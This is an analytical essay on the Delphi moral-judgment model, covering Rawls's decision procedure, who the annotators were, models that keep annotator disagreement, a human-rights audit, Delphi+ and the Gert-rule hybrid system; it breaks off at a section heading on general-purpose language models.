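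Talat and colleagues would prefer engineers to build specific safety features into machines rather than try to make the machines judge right and wrong. This works well for cars but is harder for systems that handle language, because even a filter for hateful posts depends on somebody's judgment about what is hateful. But the makers of a narrow filter can state that judgment openly, and others can dispute it.

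### Health, religion and manners

Some of Delphi's verdicts are hardly moral judgments. Talat and colleagues note that it answers "It's bad" to drinking soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is unwise but not unethical. Delphi also answers "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee both if you're Mormon and if you're pregnant, though the first answer presumably reflects a religious rule and the second a health warning. It calls cleaning a toilet with a national flag "indefensible", which is partly a political opinion.

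They trace some of the confusion to the word "should". "Should I do my homework?" may be about what I want, what would serve my goals, or what the rules require. They say only the last could be an ethical question. When a user enters a short prompt and the model replies "you should", we can't tell which question the user meant or which one the model answered.

Jiang and colleagues appeal to psychologists who see no sharp line between morals and conventions. That view may justify including table manners and perhaps religious rules, but not the soy milk example, because an allergy is not a convention and someone who ignores their own allergy usually wrongs nobody else.

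The workers who annotated Social Chemistry, the Norm Bank's largest source, marked whether each rule concerned morality, social norms, advice or plain description. The developers left those labels out of the Norm Bank, but they could have used them to report Delphi's accuracy on moral rules separately from its accuracy on advice. The distinction matters in a search for a shared morality, because people everywhere may agree that eating something you are allergic to is a bad idea without sharing any moral norm.

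### How far Rawls's method supports Delphi

*Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023), an audit of Delphi's answers on controversial US political issues, describes Delphi as an attempt to implement Rawls's 1951 decision procedure. Delphi's developers, Jiang and colleagues, similarly write that Rawls envisioned presenting many situations to various people and finding the patterns in their judgments, and that Delphi does this on a far larger scale. Their summary leaves out most of Rawls's requirements for the people and their judgments.

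The workers recruited for the source datasets had to be able to do the task, a much lower standard than Rawls set for a competent judge. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that critics have questioned the competence of the judges in earlier experiments of this kind, and respond that such studies reliably describe patterns in people's moral judgments. This is a good answer if the goal is description. But Rawls introduced competence to explain why anyone should take the resulting principles seriously, and a reliable description of incompetent judges' views would not explain that.

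He also accepted only considered judgments, and the Norm Bank's verdicts meet few of his conditions for these. Most workers met his condition of having nothing personal at stake. But he excluded hypothetical cases, and the short ETHICS scenarios and Moral Stories are invented. He also required a careful inquiry in which everyone concerned could speak, while a Social Chemistry worker might see only the title of a Reddit post by one party to a dispute. The missing detail can affect judgments. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment by Kathryn Francis and colleagues in which people chose differently when they faced a moral dilemma in virtual reality than when they read about it.

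Rawls also excluded verdicts that judges reach by consciously applying a principle. In Moral Stories, writers invented actions that followed or broke a given norm, so the verdicts come directly from a principle. In Social Chemistry, workers wrote general rules, and the verdicts on actions come from splitting up those rules. Delphi's training is less bottom-up than its developers suggest, since much of it starts from norms that people had already put into words.

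Rawls also dropped cases on which competent judges were divided, whereas most of the Norm Bank records one worker's verdict whether or not others would accept it. The ETHICS scenarios come closest to his condition, because at least four of five workers had to agree, but they make up just over 1% of the items. Jiang and colleagues say that learning from examples works when the set is "carefully curated and large enough". Rawls set no condition on size, and hasty judgments would not meet his conditions however many were collected.

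A defender could reply that these conditions make little difference in easy cases. Competent judges who carefully considered whether one may steal from a friend would surely give the same verdict as a crowdworker who took five seconds. This is probably true of much of the Norm Bank. Researchers could test how much by giving some workers more facts, more time and the other side of the story, and counting the verdicts that change. The conditions matter most when a case is hard or when the crowd shares a prejudice, which is also when people have the most reason to want guidance.

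Rawls gives Delphi's developers a respectable reason to begin with people's judgments of particular cases, and they claim to have built only that part of his method. He gives them less support against Talat and colleagues, who object that counting verdicts is no substitute for debate. One of Rawls's tests for a principle was whether competent judges would come to accept it after open discussion, so he agrees with the critics on this point.

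## Who the annotators were, and models that keep their disagreements

Most of Talat and colleagues' objections to majority verdicts would apply to any crowd. A further problem is that Delphi's crowd was small and its members had similar backgrounds. Other people would have judged some acts differently. Researchers have since tried to measure whose views the data match and to build models that keep disagreements instead of merging them into one label.

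### The people behind the Norm Bank

Jiang and colleagues had no direct access to the workers behind their source datasets, so they reprint what the original papers reported.

| Source | White | Women | Education | Connection to the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 89% | 55% | 44% bachelor's degree | 94% had spent 10 or more years there |
| Moral Stories | 77% | 49% | 42% bachelor's, 11% graduate degree | 98.5% located there |
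| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 82% | 55% | not given | not given |
| ETHICS | not given | not given | not given | writers in the US, Canada and Britain |
| Scruples pairs | not given | not given | not given | not given |

Social Chemistry's workers matter most because their judgments are the source of 87% of the Norm Bank. There were only 137 of them, about one for every 2,100 rules. The percentages work out to about 122 white workers, ten Black workers, and eight who had spent less than ten years in the United States. In the 2020 census, about 62% of the US population identified as white alone and 12% as Black alone.

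The group was less unusual in other respects. It was fairly balanced by gender, and 41% of the workers considered themselves working class. But 63% had no children, which could affect their verdicts on how parents behave. The published details leave out religion and politics, and either could affect judgments about sex, family duty or blasphemy. They also give only totals for each pool, so they don't show who gave which verdict.

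Reddit's users influenced the data too, mostly by supplying situations. Surveys have found them younger and more often male than US adults, though a single forum can differ from the whole site. Nobody recorded who voted on r/AmItheAsshole, the source of the verdicts in the Scruples anecdotes and the long ETHICS posts. The Norm Bank excludes those verdicts, but many of its questions come from quarrels that English-speaking internet users chose to post.

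### Customs in other countries

Delphi's accuracy on foreign customs is uneven. It correctly gives different verdicts for France and Vietnam on greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek, but it returns "okay" for Qatar, which Jiang and colleagues count as an error. It also wrongly keeps its default verdict of "it's normal" for eating with the left hand in India and Sri Lanka.

The Norm Bank's workers probably wrote little about greetings in Vietnam, so Delphi must have learned that custom mainly from the web text Google had used to train T5. Such text covers some customs much better than others, so more verdicts from Americans would do little to correct these errors. The developers picked the examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often Delphi gets foreign customs wrong.

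### Volunteers from 87 countries

In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) measured whose judgments the data match by asking new people to judge the same items. They recruited unpaid volunteers through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn about themselves. Across two experiments, one on hate speech and one on everyday acts, 1,096 people from 87 countries gave 16,299 answers. The experiment on everyday acts recruited 612 people with the question "Could you live with an AI and its morals?" They gave 11,294 ratings of 300 actions from Social Chemistry, on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good".

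For each group of participants, the researchers averaged the ratings of each action and compared the averages with Social Chemistry's labels and Delphi's outputs. They used Pearson's correlation:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here *xᵢ* is the group's average rating of action *i*, *yᵢ* is the label or output, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all actions. A value of 1 means *x* and *y* rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The measure doesn't reflect overall strictness, so *r* would still be 1 if a group rated every action one point below its label in the dataset.

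| Where participants had lived longest | Ratings | r with Social Chemistry | r with Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Confucian countries (such as China and Japan) | 528 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Catholic Europe | 452 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| West and South Asia | 413 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
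| Orthodox Europe | 426 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| African and Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Social Chemistry's labels also correlated more strongly with the ratings of native English speakers (0.76) than with those of other participants (0.62). Within the United States, where the researchers asked about ethnicity, the correlation was 0.73 for white participants, 0.61 for Black participants and 0.59 for Native Americans. Santy and colleagues conclude that the dataset and Delphi fit Western, white, college-educated and younger people best. GPT-4's correlations ranged from 0.74 for English-speaking and Confucian countries to 0.47 for Latin America and for African and Islamic countries.

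The size of these gaps is doubtful because some groups had far fewer participants than others. Participants gave an average of about 18 ratings each, so the figure for Latin America comes from roughly 15 people, and the one for all African and Islamic countries from roughly 17. English-speaking countries supplied about 28 ratings per action, enough to average out most individual quirks, but the African and Islamic group supplied only about one.

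A rough calculation suggests that this could have a large effect. Agreement among the English-speaking participants was 0.51 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. If we treat alpha as the reliability of a single person's ratings, the standard formula for averaged ratings implies that the group's correlation would have been only about 0.55 with one rating per action, almost exactly the African and Islamic figure. The comparison of white and Black Americans has the same problem, since they gave 3,102 and 465 ratings respectively.

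The gap between native and non-native English speakers is more secure, since non-native speakers gave about seven ratings per action. But it could partly reflect misunderstood wording, as with the Indian annotators who re-judged ETHICS scenarios. The researchers suggest that datasets match people like their original annotators, but the results for age fit this less well. The largest age group among Social Chemistry's workers was 30 to 39, yet participants aged 30 to 40 matched the labels less well (0.66) than those aged 20 to 30 (0.74), perhaps again because there were fewer of them.

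The researchers used only actions from rules that a Social Chemistry worker had marked as controversial, meaning that about half of people were likely to agree with them. Such actions are a sensible choice for testing which groups' views the labels match, but they probably make the groups seem further apart than they are on ordinary conduct. Even on these actions, every group's average ratings correlated positively with the labels. The volunteers were internet users who had chosen to take a test about AI and morals, so they may resemble one another more than their countries' populations do.

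### How the mix of annotators can reverse a label

Some of the differences were large. Women rated "telling a woman what to do" as bad on average, while men's average was close to "okay". The majority label for such an act depends on how many people from each group the researchers happen to recruit.

Suppose 70% of group A approve of an act and 20% of group B do. If 80% of the annotators come from A, overall approval is

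0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

and the majority label is "okay". If the two groups are equally represented, approval is

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45

and the label becomes "wrong", though nobody has changed their mind. The label switches when A's share of the pool falls below 60%. Recruiting more annotators in the original proportions would only make the "okay" label more certain. In most of the Norm Bank, where a single worker's judgment supplies the label, the mix changes the odds instead. A random worker would record "okay" 60% of the time from the first pool and 45% from the second.

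Researchers who know each annotator's group can give more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. This requires enough people from each of those groups, and ten Black workers are too few to estimate reliably what Black Americans think. It also requires deciding which population the label should represent, because the right weights for the United States would be wrong for the world.

Neither label describes both groups, since 80% of B disagree with "okay" and 70% of A disagree with "wrong." But annotator skew can't reverse every label. If 95% of A and 85% of B approved of an act, no mixture of the two would produce a majority against it. Acts whose labels stay the same under any mixture of the world's populations would be good candidates for a universal core, and finding them requires separate figures for each population. This is one reason it helps when researchers publish each annotator's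 answers along with the combined label, as Santy and colleagues recommend.

### Predicting each annotator separately

If a dataset records who gave each answer, a model can learn to predict each person's answers. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) did this in *Learning Moral Diversity*, using 35,108 tweets labelled by 23 trained annotators. Most tweets received three or four sets of labels. The annotators marked which of five moral concerns a tweet expressed (care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity), rather than judging whether an act was right. For each concern, the model predicted whether a given annotator had marked the virtue (such as care), the corresponding vice (such as harm), or neither.

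The researchers started with BERT, which turns a tweet into a list of 768 numbers, *h*. An ordinary classifier converts this list into a score for each of the three answers and predicts the answer with the highest score, whoever the annotator is. Ren and colleagues added an "annotator layer" that adjusts the scores for annotator *j*. Its simpler version is

scores = Wh + b + Bⱼ

where *W* and *b* are the same for everyone, and *Bⱼ* contains three numbers for that annotator, one per answer. Suppose a tweet scores 1.0 for "care" and 1.2 for "neither". The model predicts "neither" for an annotator with no bias, but "care" for one whose bias adds 0.5 to "care". The more flexible version first reduces the tweet to 256 numbers and gives each annotator a separate set of weights for them. It can therefore learn that someone responds differently to particular kinds of content, as well as that they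 use one label more often.

The researchers tested both versions on new tweets by the macro-F1 of their predictions, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Concern | One prediction for everyone | Annotator biases | Annotator weights | Gain from weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 16.6 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 7.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 | 7.7 |
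| Fairness | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 5.2 |
| Average | 62.6 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 10.2 |

Much of the disagreement was therefore predictable, which random carelessness would not be. The gains were largest for purity and authority, two of the concerns on which the annotators agreed least. But predictable disagreement isn't necessarily moral disagreement. When Ren and colleagues replaced the learned biases with each annotator's rate of using each label, the model did about equally well. Someone who often answers "neither" may want clearer evidence before marking a tweet as moral. The larger gain from separate weights is harder to explain this way, though it could still reflect different readings of the instructions.

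The method can predict an answer only if the annotator is identified. All 23 annotators appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well it would work for anyone else. The researchers also couldn't connect the patterns to age, politics or culture, because they had no access to that information about the annotators. They cite earlier work suggesting that such models gain more from learning individual habits than from learning patterns shared by a demographic group.

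Producing a single answer for each tweet was harder still. The researchers averaged the model's predictions for all 23 annotators and compared the result with the tweets' combined labels. The version with biases did about as well as a BERT model trained on the combined labels, but the version with separate weights did substantially worse. It learned each annotator's weights from only about a seventh of the tweets on average, and averaging required predictions on topics some annotators had never seen.

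Better averaging would not remove annotator skew. With the earlier pool of 80% A and 20% B, averaging the predictions of a perfect model of every annotator would again give 60% approval. But with such a model, one could change each group's weight afterwards, or require a majority in both groups before calling an act acceptable. Somebody has to choose among these rules, and requiring both majorities would let group B veto acts that most of group A accepts.

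Most of the Norm Bank lacks the repeated judgments this method needs. When Jiang and colleagues later retrained Delphi on 78,131 queries from its website, they collected answers from at least three annotators per query and kept the differing answers in the training data. Delphi still outputs only one verdict, however, and can't attribute it to anyone.

### Predicting values instead of a verdict

Some of Delphi's developers tried instead to predict the considerations that pull people towards different verdicts. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) starts from value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values that can conflict. For telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, the model lists honesty as a consideration against the lie and the friend's well-being as one in favour of it.

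To train a model called Kaleido, researchers selected 31,000 situations from queries that people had typed into Delphi's website. GPT-4 then wrote 218,000 relevant values, rights and duties, and labeled each as supporting the act, opposing it, or able to do either. Three crowdworkers checked a tenth of these entries, and all three approved 91% of them. Given a new situation, Kaleido proposes 100 considerations, scores each for relevance, and drops the irrelevant and repetitive ones.

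Having GPT-4 write the data avoids depending on 137 workers, but Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 learned from text that may favour majority views. They therefore asked 613 US residents of varied race, gender and sexual orientation whether they agreed with a sample of the entries, and found no significant differences between groups. Verdicts would have been harder to agree on, since two people can both accept that honesty counts against a lie and still disagree about whether to tell it. People's moral core, if they share one, may consist more of such considerations than of verdicts, but this study could test that only within the United States.

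A list of values doesn't settle what to do. To get a single verdict on an act *a*, the researchers add up the considerations:

V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

Here *R(v|a)* is the relevance of consideration *v*, and *V(v|a)* is positive if *v* supports the act and negative if *v* opposes it. Suppose honesty has relevance 0.9 and opposes the lie with a value of −1, while the friend's well-being has relevance 0.8 and supports the lie with a value of +1. The total is −0.1, so the verdict is against the lie. If the relevance of honesty were 0.7, the verdict would be in favour. Users can see which consideration decided the verdict, and can set the weight of any consideration they reject to zero.

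The weakness is that a consideration can be clearly relevant to a case but of minor importance. Kaleido's relevance scores in effect estimate whether GPT-4 would have listed a consideration, and they correlate only weakly (0.25 to 0.31) with the share of people who call it relevant. Groups that accept the same values but rank them differently would also get the same verdict unless someone changed the weights for each group.

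Kaleido's verdicts were less accurate than Delphi's. On Social Chemistry's three classes, Kaleido matched 48.2% of the labels, barely more than the 46.7% it would have matched by always giving the most common answer. A simple statistical adjustment to the dataset raised this to 63.0%, compared with 78.0% for Delphi. The gap was smaller on the short ETHICS scenarios, where Kaleido scored 77.9% and Delphi 86.2%. Only Delphi had trained on these datasets, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to Kaleido's approach.

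Kaleido is more useful for recognising when a single verdict would be misleading. The entropy of its output rises as the answers become more evenly balanced. Entropy was higher for scenarios that another dataset classed as ambiguous, and for Social Chemistry judgments that workers thought fewer than half of people would share. A system could use this signal to pass difficult cases to a person.

A model that lists considerations for and against an act may invent a defence for one that has none. Sorensen and colleagues tested Kaleido on ten plainly bad acts and ten plainly good ones, and it produced no support for the bad acts and no objections to the good ones. The test was small and used only extreme cases, so it doesn't show how Kaleido handles acts that one society considers indefensible and another accepts.

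## Correcting Delphi with human rights and Gert's moral rules

Recording every annotator's answer does not correct a prejudice that most annotators share. In Rawls's later method, reflective equilibrium, a principle can overrule such a common judgment. Delphi's developers tried two sets of principles. They measured Delphi's answers against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and retrained the model on selected questions to reduce its errors. They also combined Delphi with the philosopher Bernard Gert's moral rules in a system called Delphi-Hybrid.

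### The human-rights audit

Jiang and colleagues turned the Declaration into 38 short statements with a gap for a group of people, such as "… have the right to equal pay for equal work". They filled the gap with 213 descriptions, including "women", "poor people" and "people from Norway", which gave 8,094 statements. They assumed that everyone has every right in the Declaration and counted any denial as evidence of bias. Seven of the 38 statements describe a violation, for example that a group is "held in slavery or servitude", and for these they expected a negative answer.

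Delphi gave the wrong answer to 1.3% of the statements. When the researchers changed the wording from "have the right" to "should have the right", the figure fell to 0.2%. The counts below are the researchers' published error rates for each group of identities, multiplied by the number of statements. The last column is for Delphi+, the retrained model.

| Identity group | Statements | Errors with "have" | Errors with "should have" | Delphi+ errors with "have" |
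|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socio-economic status | 494 | 30 (6.07%) | 6 | 10 |
| Continent of origin | 304 | 9 (2.96%) | 0 | 7 |
| Country of origin | 2,546 | 46 (1.81%) | 4 | 28 |
| Politics | 190 | 2 (1.05%) | 0 | 1 |
| Nationality | 722 | 7 (0.97%) | 2 | 2 |
| Race and ethnicity | 798 | 5 (0.63%) | 0 | 1 |
| Disability | 1,026 | 4 (0.39%) | 2 | 4 |
| Religion | 456 | 1 (0.22%) | 0 | 2 |
| Appearance | 494 | 1 (0.20%) | 1 | 0 |
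| Gender, sexual orientation, personality | 1,064 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8,094 | 105 (1.30%) | 15 | 55 |

Almost three quarters of the 105 errors concern people's social position or country. Delphi did worst on poor, homeless and lower-class people, and on people from countries such as North Korea and Iran. This fits a remark in the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* that less privileged parents might feel Delphi's opinions favoured the rich. Delphi also denied some rights to wealthy, able-bodied and beautiful people, though less often. Jiang and colleagues suggest that writers seldom mention such traits except to criticise privilege, so the words may have acquired a negative tone.

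The audit misses much of the prejudice that users had found on the public website. In the audit, Delphi made no errors about sexual orientation and only five about race. On the website, it had ranked being straight above being gay when users asked it to compare the two, and it had given a racist answer about a Black man walking towards someone at night. People can accept that a group has equal rights and still think badly of its members, and a model trained on people's judgments can reproduce both attitudes. A low error rate in this audit is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of prejudice.

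### Whether a denied right is a moral error

"People from North Korea have the right to leave any country, including their own" can be a claim about law or about morality. It is false if it means that the North Korean government permits them to leave, but true as a claim about human rights if the Declaration is correct, because under the Declaration people have these rights even when their governments violate them. If a model classifies the statement as false, its answer may be a moral error or an accurate description of North Korea.

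A denial of "poor people have the right to own property" is harder to excuse. The law in nearly every country lets poor people own property, so the denial would be legally as well as morally false. It would be defensible only if "have the right to" meant "can afford to". More likely, a model would give this answer because "poor" often appears in English near words for lacking things.

The statements about violations are the easiest to read as statements of fact. If Delphi accepts that homeless people "are arbitrarily arrested, detained, or exiled", its answer counts as bias, but the sentence is true of some homeless people and a human-rights campaigner might write it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that some errors may come from misunderstanding language, but they counted every error as bias because they could not easily tell the two causes apart.

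They interpret the effect of "should" as a sign that Delphi distinguishes the present world from an ideal one. The results give this some support, since Delphi made only 15 errors with "should" and so must have got right at least 90 of the 105 statements it had got wrong before. But every statement with "should" has the same correct answer, so a program that accepted all of them would score perfectly. Delphi may simply have learned that sentences of the form "these people should have the right to" usually express something people approve of. Adding statements about undeserved rights would help to separate the two explanations, because a model that understood the statements would reject "burglars should have the right to keep what they steal".

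The developers built Delphi to predict the judgments of US crowdworkers, but the audit compares its answers with a charter. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is prescriptive, and they chose it as a minimal one that most people could accept. If most crowdworkers would agree that homeless people have these rights, Delphi's denials are also bad predictions, and more data could correct them. If not, Delphi predicted the crowdworkers' judgments correctly, and the errors found in the audit are theirs. Asking a sample of workers about the 105 statements would have distinguished the two kinds of error.

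### Delphi+

To make Delphi+, Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 questions that visitors had typed into the public website. Roughly 13,000 were about gender, 16,000 about race, and 30,000 about other identities such as religion and nationality. The rest were common questions on general subjects. At least three annotators saw each question with Delphi's answer and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. This produced about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs, which the researchers added to the Norm Bank before retraining the model.

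Errors in the human-rights audit fell from 1.3% to 0.7% with "have", a substantial drop of 50 errors. With "should have", they fell from 0.19% to 0.14%, a difference of four statements out of 8,094, which could easily be chance. Accuracy on the Norm Bank stayed the same.

The gains were uneven. Errors about socio-economic status fell by two thirds, but those about disability did not change, and those about religion rose from one to two. The choice of training questions may partly explain this. The researchers found questions about identities by searching for keywords, and all 17 of their nationality keywords are among the 19 nationalities in the audit. Errors about nationalities fell from seven to two. The keywords include hardly any names of countries, and errors about people "from" particular countries fell less sharply, from 46 to 28. The counts are small, but they suggest that the new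 data helped most with the groups it mentioned. The overlap between the keywords and the audit also makes the audit a less independent test of Delphi+ than of Delphi.

The correction method may have left some bad answers uncorrected. Checking an existing answer is quicker than judging the question from scratch, but people tend to keep a suggested answer unless it is clearly wrong.

Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi+ as approximating top-down correction, but acknowledge that the judgments still come from a crowd. The researchers chose which subjects needed more data, and annotators decided the answers. This method can work well when the model has misjudged what people think, as it surely had when it approved of genocide that makes everybody happy. But it can't correct a prejudice that most annotators share, because they would approve the prejudiced answer or write it themselves.

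### Gert's common morality

For Delphi-Hybrid, Jiang and colleagues wanted rules that did not depend on annotators. Philosophers and psychologists have not produced a complete list of the rules behind people's moral judgments. The developers chose Gert's rules because he had tried to describe the moral system that most thoughtful people already use.

In *How common morality relates to business and the professions*, Gert compares this system to a language, whose speakers can follow its rules without being able to state them. He argues that people overestimate moral disagreement because disputed questions such as abortion are more interesting to discuss than the great majority of cases, on which everyone agrees. His system starts from five harms that all rational people want to avoid unless they have an adequate reason not to: death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure. Five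 rules forbid causing these harms, and five more concern conduct that usually leads to harm: do not deceive, keep your promises, do not cheat, obey the law, and do your duty, meaning what your job or other role requires.

The system also contains ideals, such as relieving pain and preventing death. Morality encourages but does not require people to follow them, since nobody could relieve everyone's pain. Acting on an ideal can still justify breaking a rule. Gert's example is breaking a trivial promise in order to help an injured person.

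To decide whether breaking a rule is justified, one first describes the act using only its morally relevant features, such as which harms it causes and prevents, what the person harmed believes and wants, whether a better alternative exists, and whether the situation is an emergency. One then compares what would happen if everyone knew that this kind of violation was allowed with what would happen if everyone knew that it was not. This comparison is meant to stop people from making exceptions for themselves. For example, someone who cheats on an exam fails the comparison if they would not want everyone to know that such cheating is allowed.

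Gert did not think this procedure always gives a single answer. Informed and impartial people can rank harms differently, as when they disagree about whether a lower speed limit is worth the loss of freedom. They can also disagree about whether the rules protect animals or foetuses. He considered it "dangerous" to offer a system that people could apply mechanically, because not every moral problem has a unique correct solution.

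### How Delphi-Hybrid reaches a verdict

Delphi-Hybrid is a mechanical system that uses Gert's rules. One of the developers' example inputs is "shooting a bear to save your child".

A program first splits the sentence at linking words into "shooting a bear" and "save your child". GPT-3 then paraphrases the whole sentence, for example as "defending your child by shooting a bear". Filters remove any paraphrase that differs too much in length or does not mean the same thing. Delphi judges the original sentence, each paraphrase and each part separately. Its verdicts on the paraphrases provide a check, since rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the verdict.

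Another language model, COMET, supplies everyday background knowledge. It learned from 1.33 million short statements about events, including what people usually want beforehand and how others see them afterwards. For killing a bear, its inferences include that the person wanted to protect themselves, needed a gun, and seems brave. COMET generates five inferences of each of 11 types, or 55 per event. A program counts the words in them that relate to each of Gert's rules, and hand-written instructions turn the counts into judgments. Under one instruction, an act is probably neutral if the signs of protecting life are stronger than the signs of killing.

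The next step combines all these judgments in a graph. Each judgment is a point, marked positive, neutral or negative, and a line joins any two that logically conflict. For example, a line would join opposite verdicts on two paraphrases of the same act. The system then decides which judgments to keep by finding the largest possible value of

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ,  where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ

Here *xᵢ* is 1 if the system keeps judgment *i* and 0 if it drops it, and *wᵢ* is that judgment's weight. The second sum covers the conflicting pairs. The condition allows *xᵢⱼ* to be 1 only if the system drops at least one judgment of the pair, so each resolved conflict adds one point. Delphi's verdicts on the full sentence and its paraphrases have weight 3, while its verdicts on the parts and the judgments from Gert's rules have weight 1. The developers chose these weights using separate development data. A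 majority vote among the remaining judgments gives the final verdict, which for the bear is neutral.

### A worked example

This invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose Delphi judges "stealing a car to raise money for charity" positively, but judges one paraphrase of it and "stealing a car" negatively. Two of Gert's rules also give negative judgments. To keep the numbers small, we ignore the part about raising money and assume that the positive verdict conflicts with each of the four negative ones.

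| Judgments kept | Total weight | Conflicts resolved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Only the positive verdict | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Only the four negative judgments | 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6 | 4 | 10 |

No other combination scores more than 9, so the system drops Delphi's verdict on the full sentence and returns a negative verdict. A simple vote among all five judgments would have given the same result by four to one.

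The optimisation matters more when Delphi repeats its mistake. Suppose Delphi's verdicts on the full sentence and the paraphrase are both positive, but three judgments from Gert's rules are negative, which creates six conflicts. Keeping only Delphi's two verdicts scores 6 + 6 = 12, while keeping only the three rules scores 3 + 6 = 9, as does keeping everything. The system therefore drops the rules and returns a positive verdict, even though three of the five judgments were negative. With these weights, seven negative judgments from the rules would be needed to outweigh two positive verdicts from Delphi.

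Delphi's predictions can outweigh Gert's rules, so the rules are not constraints in the usual sense. They help most when Delphi's verdict changes with the wording, as it often did on the questions that embarrassed its developers. If Delphi makes the same mistake on every paraphrase, each paraphrase adds weight to it.

The number of judgments each rule contributes also matters. On the project's code page, *An Empirical Investigation of Machines' Capabilities for Moral Judgment*, Jiang and colleagues explain that one rule can produce several points in the graph, depending on engineering details. For example, the system can apply "do not kill" to the whole event and again to one part of it. A programmer who writes two versions of that rule and one of "do not deceive" makes the rule against killing contribute twice as many judgments, perhaps without meaning to make a moral decision.

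### Better on hard questions, worse on ordinary ones

The developers tested Delphi-Hybrid on morally charged questions from the public website that were difficult for Delphi. They took the majority view of five annotators as the correct answer to each. Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on these questions, but 2.0 points less accurate on a sample from the Norm Bank. It gave a negative verdict on "mass genocide for greater good", which Delphi had got wrong. Delphi judged "achieve a greater good" positively, but it judged "mass genocide" and the paraphrases negatively, and the judgments from the rule against killing were also negative.

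Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on what people ask. If a share *q* of their questions resembles the difficult set and the rest resemble the Norm Bank, the change in accuracy is 3.7*q* − 2.0(1 − *q*), which is positive only if *q* is above about 35%. The share is probably lower for ordinary users. But accuracy counts all errors equally, and approving of genocide is a much worse error than calling a harmless habit rude. The rule-based part is optional, so a developer could use it only for serious questions if there were a reliable way to recognise them.

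Jiang and colleagues consider the result notable because systems that people can inspect are often less accurate. A user can see from the graph that a verdict came from the rule against killing, or change a rule that gave a bad result. This is an advantage over Delphi, which gives no reasons. The explanation is only partial, however, because nobody can see why Delphi made the judgments that largely determine the final verdict.

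The graph also leaves out much of Gert's reasoning. Delphi-Hybrid uses his list of rules, but it replaces his procedure for justifying exceptions with word counts, which do not account for what would happen if everyone knew that an act was allowed. In the bear example, it applies "do not kill" to an animal, although Gert thought people would always disagree about whether the rule covers animals. It also has to return a verdict even where he thought there was no single right one. Delphi-Hybrid's results, good or bad, therefore provide little evidence for or against Gert's theory.

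### Choosing the rules

Jiang and colleagues write that using Gert's theory does not mean they endorse it, and that developers could apply other sets of rules. The software would run equally well with the rules of a caste system, for example. They also suggest that users could adapt the rules to their own moral preferences, which could remove protections as easily as add them.

The choice of moral framework would matter even among respectable candidates. The Declaration includes rights to social security, education and an adequate standard of living. Gert's rules forbid harming people but do not in general require helping them. Keulartz, in *Comments on Bernard Gert. Gert's Common Morality*, objects that this makes all redistribution and redress optional, so that nobody can expect it of anyone. Under Gert's rules, a law or a job can create a duty to help, but the rules do not themselves give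 a homeless person a claim to housing. So they would be of limited use in correcting Delphi's errors about poor and homeless people, who belong to the identity group with the highest error rate in the audit.

Stratton-Lake's (2005) review of Gert's book *Common Morality* raises a similar difficulty. Many people think it is wrong, not merely less than ideal, to refuse to help someone when helping would require almost no sacrifice. The British philosopher W. D. Ross counted helping others among the basic moral duties, and many philosophers regard his theory as the most accurate account of common-sense morality. Gert's ten rules alone would not prohibit walking past a drowning child, but a version of Delphi-Hybrid with Ross's duties might classify it as wrong.

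Delphi's developers had hoped to limit the influence of researchers' own values by learning from a crowd, but correcting the crowd brings that influence back. The developers chose the charter, the list of identities, the subjects for Delphi+, the ten rules and the weights. These choices need not be arbitrary. The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions, which is some evidence of broad acceptance, at least among governments in 1948. Gert argued that all impartial rational people would accept his system. But these are arguments about which principles deserve authority, and training a model on more judgments cannot replace them.

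Gert denied that a vote can make a policy morally acceptable, because a majority can vote to take away a minority's freedom without justification. He thought voting was suitable only for choosing among options that are already acceptable. But the developers scored Delphi-Hybrid, which includes his rules, by how well it matched the majority of five annotators. They were testing whether Gert's rules help a machine predict the crowd's judgments, and on difficult questions they did. Rawls, by contrast, wanted principles that could justify overruling the crowd. If most annotators had approved of an unjust act and Gert's rules had led Delphi-Hybrid to reject it, the developers would have counted the rejection as an error.

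## General-purpose language models: matching verdicts without matching reasons

Delphi+ and Delphi-Hybrid both build on a model trained on the Norm Bank. Jiang and colleagues considered such training necessary because GPT-3 had done badly on their test, and concluded that language models need "moral textbooks". In 2025 Jiang and colleagues repeated the claim after testing GPT-4, writing that neither larger scale nor general alignment training, which makes a model behave as its developers intend, is enough for a model to fully predict human moral judgment. Later models can be used to test this claim because they learn mainly from general text and from feedback on their answers.

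### Whether models still need a moral textbook

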